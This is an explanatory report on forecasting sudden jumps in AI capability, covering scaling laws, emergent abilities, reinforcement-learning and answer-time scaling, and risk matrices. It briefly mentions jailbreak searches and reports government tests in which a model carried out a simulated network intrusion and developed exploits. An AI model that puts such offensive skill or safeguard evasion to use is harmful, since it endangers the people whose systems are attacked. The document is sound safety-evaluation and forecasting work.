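# Anticipating sudden jumps in AI capability: what scaling laws can forecast and how to plan for what they cannot

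## Knowing that a jump may come without knowing what it will be

AI systems have improved steadily for years, but some of their abilities have appeared abruptly. For example, one large language model could add three-digit numbers when much smaller models of the same design could not. A capability jump is a gain like this, much larger than the earlier trend implied. Developers and governments have good reason to expect more jumps, since companies keep building stronger models and jumps have happened before. But they mostly do not know which abilities will appear, when, or what people will do with them.

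A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using patterns learned from data. Its parameters are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model handles an input. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating point operations, or FLOP. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text. The pretraining loss is its average error on these predictions, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to its size, training data or training compute.

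Developers can forecast a model's loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method. The company trained smaller models in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then fitted a scaling law to the results and extrapolated it to GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. The finished model's loss on computer code that was not in the training data was very close to the forecast.

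OpenAI's staff also had some success forecasting an actual skill. They used HumanEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models) made up of short programming problems. From the results of models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, they forecast how well GPT-4 would do on groups of these problems. The forecasts were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest. The staff left out the 15 hardest problems, and they needed problems that the small models could solve at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there was no trend to extend.

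The forecasts in the GPT-4 Technical Report did not include its most striking result, a score around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored around the bottom tenth. The report states that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gives the Hindsight Neglect task as an example. This task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome went against them. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further drop instead of an improvement.

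Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had described the general problem a year before, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They observed that loss falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters, and that lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks. But performance on any single task can still jump suddenly. A single task covers a tiny part of what a model might output, so performance on it can change quickly even when overall performance changes smoothly, much as a season's average temperature is easier to forecast than a given day's weather.

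The comparison with weather explains how we can expect a jump without knowing what it will be, but it may make AI forecasting look more advanced than it is. Meteorologists have records of many thousands of past days and know how far a day can stray from the average. Nobody has a comparable record for the abilities of AI models, and Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when or why abrupt gains occur. They also pointed out that predictable loss makes large training runs a safer investment, which encourages companies to build models even though some of their abilities can't be predicted and become apparent only afterwards.

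Some abilities go unnoticed until long after a model is finished, because no one has given it the right input. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this by having language models predict whether a criminal defendant would offend again, a task they thought no one should give to a language model. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% on the same data for COMPAS, a risk score built for the purpose. The model also showed a racial bias similar to that of COMPAS.

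Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. It can produce a jump without a new model. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

### Where jumps sit among the unknowns

Risk analysts often sort such mixtures of knowledge and ignorance with an awareness-understanding matrix. It is commonly called the Rumsfeld matrix, after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns" at a press briefing in 2002. Analysts classify each risk by whether people are aware of it and whether they understand it, meaning they have evidence about how the failure works.

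*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applied the matrix to AI as part of a larger procedure borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, and matched each cell with methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) used the matrix to sort existing safety tests. The examples below draw on both papers, and the methods come from the first.

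| Cell | State of knowledge | An AI example | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | People are aware of the risk and understand it | A model produces toxic text in response to well-documented prompts | Measurement, quantification, systematic narrowing of the hazards |
| Known unknowns | People are aware of the risk but do not understand it | A sudden advance in ability that past trends give reason to expect, in a form nobody can specify | Scenario modelling, projection simulations, forward-looking threat modelling |
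| Unknown knowns | The knowledge exists, but those assessing the system overlook the risk | A model fails on data unlike its training data, a problem familiar to machine-learning researchers and rare in safety tests | Monitoring after release, rigorous testing, critical review of assumptions |
| Unknown unknowns | People are neither aware of the risk nor understand it | Several AI agents interact and fall into a harmful pattern that no one had foreseen | Adaptive threat modelling, exploration of failure modes, repeated assessment |

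The last example was an unknown unknown only until somebody identified it, since a risk that someone can write in a table is no longer one. Which cell a risk belongs in depends on whose knowledge is being considered, and it can change over time. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had formed Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software, because of abilities it had observed in a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had test results while outsiders could still only guess at the model's abilities.

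Wisakanto and colleagues class sudden capability advances as known unknowns. They think scaling laws and the record of past progress are grounds for expecting such advances, but not for predicting their exact form or implications. This seems right, and it means that an analyst can't find a failure rate by counting failures, as with a known known, when no model has yet shown the ability in question.

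Three methods let planners prepare for a jump without knowing which ability will come next. In scenario modelling, they write several internally consistent accounts of the future and test a plan against each. In a projection simulation, analysts run trends forward many times under different assumptions and look at the spread of results. In forward-looking threat modelling, they start from an ability that a model might acquire and trace, step by step, how someone could use it to do harm.

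Yu and colleagues sorted 210 AI safety benchmarks into the matrix. They placed 170 of them (81%) among the known knowns, 33 among the known unknowns, five among the unknown knowns and two among the unknown unknowns. The sorting involved judgement, and they present the exact counts as indicative only.

Even the figure of 33 probably overstates how much work bears on capability jumps. Most of the examples that Yu and colleagues give for this cell are automated searches for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. These searches look for new instances of a familiar failure in an existing model. A jump may occur in a model that doesn't exist yet, which a benchmark can't test. Adding more benchmarks would therefore only partly correct the imbalance.

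### Three things that "jump" can mean

People use the word "jump" for three different events, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

One kind of jump occurs between model sizes within a family. The relevant evidence comes from giving the same test to models that differ in little except scale. In one of three cases that Ganguli and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion model reached 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. In another, a Google family of program-writing models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

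The remaining case is DeepMind's Gopher, on a broad multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%. Versions under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Because this comparison skips a more than fortyfold increase in size, it cannot show how steeply scores rose in between. Researchers also dispute how much of such leaps is real and how much comes from the scoring method. A low score may also mean that testers failed to bring out an ability the model has, and Wisakanto and colleagues stress that tests put only a lower bound on what a model can do.

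A jump can also mean that a new model is further ahead than the pace of recent releases implied. Checking for this kind of jump requires a trend fitted to scores over time from many models and developers. Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, described the model's skill at turning software flaws into working attacks as a "step-change" over previous frontier models. That doesn't establish that the model was ahead of the trend, because in a fast-moving field a large improvement over earlier models may be what the trend predicts. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

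In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI merged about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The jump was real by this measure, but its size is quite uncertain.

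A trend of this kind does not show what caused it. According to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), suspects instead that the gain came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at hacking in particular. If Millidge is right, an outsider who knew the training plan could have seen the jump coming, because the developer would have been training for it, but knowing the plan would have helped much less if the newsletter is right.

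Then there are jumps in consequences, where a modest gain in ability carries a model past some practical threshold. AISI tests models on a simulated attack against a corporate network, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22. Six more steps is a solid improvement and hardly a bewildering one, but no model had ever finished the whole attack, and Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. An attacker gets little from half a break-in. (AISI had directed the model to attack and given it network access, and the target was a vulnerable network in a controlled test, so the result does not carry over directly to defended systems.)

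Analysts cannot locate such thresholds from benchmark scores alone. They also need facts about the world outside the model, such as how quickly companies repair flaws or how many errors an employer will tolerate. Bengio and colleagues remark that an 80% success rate on software tasks is probably too low for a system to work alone in many professional settings. If so, a small gain that passes the required level may change such workplaces more than a large gain that stops below it.

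Records from the field are the most direct evidence of a jump in consequences, but they are hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that reports of serious software flaws at 21 organisations ran 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview's results for curl, a heavily audited piece of software, were one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advance in finding them was unclear. Whatever caused the jump in reports, the people who had to repair the flaws faced the same workload.

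Jumps in consequences are also the easiest to miss in advance, because the scores before them may look ordinary. AI developers' safety policies mostly compare a model's current capabilities with preset milestones. Wisakanto and colleagues object that this gives developers no adequate way to anticipate a jump that emerges from "seemingly incremental advances". A test that records only whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold gives the same result for a model one small step short of it as for a model nowhere near it.

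## What scaling laws predict

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to know beforehand roughly how good the result will be. Scaling laws give an estimate from much cheaper runs. They work best for pretraining loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the standard formula:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

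N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but each tenfold increase removes less loss than the one before.

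Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model like that, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the second model needs a hundred times as much, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^23. The extra compute halves the part of the loss that scale can remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but the total loss falls by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81. This raises the geometric mean probability that the model gives the correct next token from about 14% to about 16%. Nobody could tell from these numbers whether the larger model can add three-digit numbers or break into a corporate network.

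### Kaplan, Chinchilla and GPT-4

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had fitted simpler laws without the floor E. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found smooth trends, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. When data was plentiful, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowered it by about 11%. The trend with compute has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found nearly the same exponent, about 0.05, in almost every study that fitted a law without a floor.

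Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use compute did not hold up. For ten times as much compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 60% for Gopher, and did better on many other tasks.

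Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the earlier error on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training updates shrink over a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all their models, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. A scaling law can therefore fit its data well and still lead its users to build the wrong model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the Chinchilla allocation was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and four times for one on the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model.

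OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 is still the best-known success. The company used a version of the formula with compute as the only input, loss = aC^b + c, where c is the floor. Compute alone is enough when a developer has already decided how to divide it between model size and data. OpenAI extrapolated over at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but it had developed training methods designed to behave predictably across scales, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes as a core part of the project. Outsiders can't reuse the law because the report omits the model's size and training compute, and its chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

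### From small runs to a forecast

To fit a law, researchers train many small models with different combinations of N and D and record each one's final loss. A program then searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the results, giving little weight to outliers. Careful researchers also hold back some larger runs and check the fitted law against them. To predict the loss of a model they plan to build, researchers enter its N and D into the formula.

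The last step is the risky one, because small differences between fits grow the further the fits are extrapolated. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best amount of training data in several ways from overlapping sets of experiments. Two of these methods gave 7.7 and 9.2 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters, which is close enough for most purposes, but 26.5 and 94.1 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters.

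*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The paper concludes that the formula "is not a great predictive model", but notes that Hoffmann and colleagues meant it for balancing model size against data.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning led many researchers to conclude that very small models are useless for fitting scaling laws. Tuning a model means choosing its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that are fixed before training. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 hyperparameter configurations at each scale, they could see no law. With 16 they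 still couldn't estimate one reliably. A law appeared with 64 but was imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A short search will therefore often miss the best settings for a small model but find nearly the best for a larger one, and this uneven error hides the trend. The extra searching is feasible because small models take little compute to train. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

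Distant forecasts were unreliable even after thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws gave similar predictions near the tested sizes but diverged at larger ones, where the prediction depends mostly on the floor E. Small models are far above the floor, so they provide little evidence of where it is. This affected a comparison of two placements for normalisation layers, a standard component of language models. The design that did worse at the tested sizes was predicted to overtake the other eventually if each design's floor was estimated separately, but never if the two shared a floor. Both forecasts used the same experiments, so the long-range result depended on an assumption that the data could not settle.

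### Where a law stops applying

A fitted law applies only to one training recipe, including the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on C4, a public collection of web text, with the two exponents set equal. Its constants put the floor, the loss no model can go below, at about 1.87 and give a loss of 2.02 for a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of data. That floor is higher than the 1.81 loss calculated above for the model ten times larger, because some text is harder to predict than other text. For the same reason, comparing the losses of two companies' models, trained and tested on different text, is little guide to which is better.

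The formula also has no term for a new method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) had to refit it for diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in many steps instead of writing one token after another. The exponents were similar to those for ordinary models, but making the best use of a given compute budget took 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as under the Chinchilla law. Researchers can refit a law quickly once a method exists, but before then they have no training runs to fit it to. This is why no pretraining law could have forecast the jump that came with reasoning models.

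Some scaling curves change slope even when the training method stays the same. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) proposes a formula for such curves. It starts from an ordinary scaling law and adds any number of "breaks", points where the slope changes. Each break has three constants, for its position, its sharpness and the size of the change in slope. The formula's extrapolations were more accurate than those of all four earlier formulas tested on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks.

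Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and varied the number of training examples. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve correctly only by including results from models trained on at least 720. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging over infinitely many runs, and still needed points from about 415 upwards, because the data below the break contained almost no sign of it. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that is far enough beyond the data. A smooth trend so far is therefore weak evidence against a sudden change later.

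### Reinforcement learning and answer time

Pretraining is now only part of the compute that determines what a model can do. Developers also spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Scores in this phase have a maximum, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

score = S + (M − S) / (1 + (H/C)^k)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, S is the starting score and M is the ceiling. H is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises.

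In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. Each ceiling applies only to a particular training recipe, not to reinforcement learning in general. For example, using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

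This extrapolation is much shorter than OpenAI's, covering a factor of two in compute instead of 10,000. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Some runs with small batches (fewer problems per update) kept improving on the test problems while their scores on outside benchmarks stalled.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such forecasts carry over to other tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, although the line rises forever and the curve levels off. The later results followed the line more closely when the model trained only on mathematics, but levelled off when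 the training also included programming problems. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks, but brittle for coding and planning.

Forecasting which other skills will improve is even harder. The same team gave two models, Qwen and Gemma, identical mathematics training, and on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also fits laws for reinforcement learning, but argues that they do not exist for every training environment. Developers should therefore treat these curves as short-range forecasts for tasks similar to the training tasks.

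Users can also apply compute when a trained model answers a question. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to do this. A model can extend a single line of reasoning, produce many complete answers from which a program selects one, or search among partial answers and drop the unpromising ones. These methods fail in different ways, and Hariri and colleagues object to treating them as a single "budget".

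The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest to predict, at least in theory. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts are very useful to someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

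When answers can't be checked reliably, another method has to choose among them, and more attempts can make the result worse. Hariri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this happened because a larger pool gave an imperfect scoring model more chances to prefer a wrong answer that looked good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that accuracy rises with the logarithm of answer-time compute, but warns that accuracy can fall when errors accumulate in very long chains of reasoning. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) notes that the best method also depends on how hard the question is. A forecast for one set of questions and one way of choosing answers may therefore fail for another.

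An estimate of a model's ability based on training compute alone could miss large gains from answer-time compute. By the guide's estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates 64 times as many tokens can match a 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning tasks. Answer-time compute also affects which models are worth building. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train some small models on far more data than the Chinchilla-optimal amount because smaller models are cheaper to run.

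## Why steady improvement can produce sudden abilities

An emergent ability is one that smaller models of a family lack and larger ones show, with little sign of it at sizes in between. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) brought the term into wide use by collecting dozens of examples. Typically, scores stayed near chance while training compute grew many times over, then rose well above chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted these abilities.

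One example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in architecture. Some techniques were emergent too, such as prompting a model to write out its reasoning, which beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

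The size at which an ability appeared also depended on the model family. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. Better training data may have been one reason.

These abilities are common today, so the examples are useful mainly as evidence of how abilities appear. Wei and colleagues found few convincing explanations for the pattern. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, each with different implications for forecasting.

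### All-or-nothing scores

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. It found that over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches the correct one exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most probable. Under both rules, a model can improve a great deal before its score changes.

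To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models arithmetic problems and scored the same outputs in two ways. The share of fully correct answers jumped with model size, but the number of digits someone would have to change, add or remove to correct each answer fell smoothly. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right. Earlier tests had too few problems to detect such low success rates.

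Researchers have deliberately produced apparent jumps by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

On this account, a forecaster should extrapolate a smoother score and work out the all-or-nothing score from it, but the second step is difficult. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were near chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

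### Tasks with many steps

All-or-nothing scoring has the strongest effect when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a model completes each of k independent steps with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^k.

| Success rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | about 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
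| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% makes almost no visible difference on the 50-step task, but raising it from 95% to 99% takes the model from usually failing to usually succeeding. A model has an even chance of finishing the 10-step task when its failure rate per step is about 7%, and of finishing the 50-step task when that rate is about 1.4%. Models should therefore become able to complete tasks of the same kind in a predictable order, from shortest to longest.

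The steps in a real task are rarely independent. A model may correct its own mistakes, or its mistakes may be concentrated in a few hard problems, leaving the others free of error. In both cases the model succeeds more often than p^k implies, so a forecast based on that formula may predict that the ability will arrive later than it does.

Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, linked this arithmetic to model size. They measured how often the correct next token was a model's top choice, or among its top few, in 24 models from four families. The negative logarithm of this share fell as a power of model size, with a fit about as good as that of ordinary scaling laws. If a task requires k correct tokens in a row, this gives

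probability of success ≈ e^(−ck/N^a)

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are fitted constants. As N grows, the probability stays near zero, rises and then levels off near one, which is the S-shape of many emergent abilities.

Yue and colleagues conclude that emergence is a predictable result of smooth progress on single tokens. This explains the shape of the jumps but not how quickly they happen. For a model's top choice, they found an exponent a below 0.1. With a = 0.1, going from 10% to 90% success would take more than ten trillion times as many parameters, however long the task, because a longer task moves the curve towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% at three-digit addition took only 13 times as many parameters, which would need an exponent of about 0.9.

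The models' accuracy on the steps of addition must therefore have improved much faster than their accuracy on ordinary text. All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate such an improvement, but it can't explain why the steps improved so quickly. Wei and colleagues similarly pointed out that a jump in final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps become better than chance.

### A threshold in the loss

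Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same body of text. On 12 sets of questions, models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. Those four were exam questions and school mathematics problems, with one set of each in English and one in Chinese.

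Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring had caused this pattern. For the two exams, they replaced accuracy first with the probability a model gave the correct option, and then with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities given to all the options. The threshold remained in both cases. The Brier score improved a little before the threshold, but was no better there than the score from giving each of the four options 25%. A smooth score can therefore improve just because a model becomes less confident in its wrong answers.

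It is unclear what the models learn at the threshold. They may partly be learning the format, since other research has found that scores on MMLU, the English exam collection, jump once a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions. But the threshold was at about the same loss for the mathematics problems, which were not multiple-choice.

A known threshold is useful because forecasters can use a scaling law to estimate which planned model will cross it. However, the figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Du and colleagues found it only by training models that crossed it, and they warn that larger models will not necessarily reveal further thresholds.

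### Changes inside the model

Skills can also appear suddenly because a model's internal workings have changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this. In one theory it describes, models learn many separate units of skill, each perhaps abruptly. The units occur at different frequencies in the training data, so models learn them at different times, and the average loss still falls smoothly. This would explain how a reliable scaling law and sudden abilities can coexist.

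The best-documented case in language models is the induction head. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". One head marks each word with the word before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", another head, the induction head, searches for a word that followed "cat" earlier, finds "sat" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The same procedure works for any repeated pattern, including one that never occurred in training.

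Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models during training. Induction heads formed in a short period early on, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

Single-layer models cannot form the necessary pair of heads, and they did not improve in this way. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, single-layer models improved in this way too, and deeper models did so earlier than before. This is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement in small models, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

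Grokking is an even more striking delayed jump. For example, a small network learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, soon gets every training example right but fails on new ones. After a long period with no visible progress, it rapidly learns to solve the new ones too.

Barez and colleagues describe how researchers examined the inner workings of such a network and found that it had been making progress all along. It had first memorised the answers, then gradually built a general method based on trigonometry. Its score on new problems jumped when the general method was complete and the memorised answers faded.

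Researchers can predict when some of these changes will happen. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads form.

In that paper's fit, doubling the amount of text per update cuts the number of updates needed by about 28%, and doubling the length of each passage cuts it by about 34%. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits similar laws to the time a network takes to grok. On settings left out of the fit, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and the worst tenth of predictions were wrong by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the setting.

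These forecasts concern mechanisms that researchers had already identified. Barez and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking apply to pretraining large language models.

### The luck of the run

Two training runs with the same design and data can produce models with different abilities because their random seeds differ. The seed is a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. At the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, though at different points in training. At smaller sizes, some never learned it.

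The skill appeared when several attention heads learned the right patterns. The researchers copied these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, which was enough to recover most of the skill.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

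A researcher who trains one model at each size may see a sudden jump even when the chance that a training run succeeds rises gradually with size. Averaging many runs at each size gives a smooth curve, but the average may not be close to any actual model's score. For example, if 30% of runs score 90% and the rest score zero, the average is 27%, but no model scores near that.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the task instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. They found a similar split when they randomly reset the last layer of a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with exam questions. Only some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, whereas all the copies of a model three times the size learned it. The copies' losses on the training text showed no such split, so even an accurate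 forecast of that loss would not have shown which copies would learn the format.

Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times, so the role of luck at that scale is unknown. In these experiments, luck mattered most for models only just large enough to learn the task. Frontier models may also be only just large enough for a new ability when they first show it.

### Which jumps give warning

In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer suggested that the mirage result might end the worry about larger models having unpredictable abilities. But the paper itself states only that some reported jumps are mirages, and explicitly does not rule out real ones. Barez and colleagues take a similar view of the later evidence, accepting that scoring explains some cases but pointing to sharp changes in smooth scores, in the losses on individual examples and inside models.

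Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can matter, because many harms are all-or-nothing. An exploit, for example, either works or fails. In such cases the strict score measures danger better, but the smoother one is more useful for forecasting. In AISI's simulated network attack, forecasters could have anticipated Claude Mythos Preview's success only by tracking the number of completed steps.

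Jumps that come from scoring or from long tasks therefore give the clearest early signal. Testers can detect it by awarding partial credit or by making many more attempts. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time will probably fail 100 attempts in a row but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

Developers can also get early warning of jumps that depend on luck by training small models repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues found that some runs succeeded at much smaller sizes than most runs needed. If one run in ten succeeds, a developer who trains a single model will probably miss the ability, but training 20 gives an 88% chance of seeing it at least once.

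Loss thresholds are harder to anticipate because scores on the task may show no real progress before a model crosses one. Forecasters can get warning only from a comparable model that has already crossed the threshold.

Changes inside a model may signal a coming jump in ability but be hard to recognise. In a grokking network, the general method develops long before the score improves, and researchers can track it with a suitable measurement. But they usually design that measurement by studying the finished mechanism, then apply it to earlier saved versions of the model. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. For an ability that no model has yet shown, there is no finished mechanism to study, although some forecasting methods try to bring the ability out early in small models.

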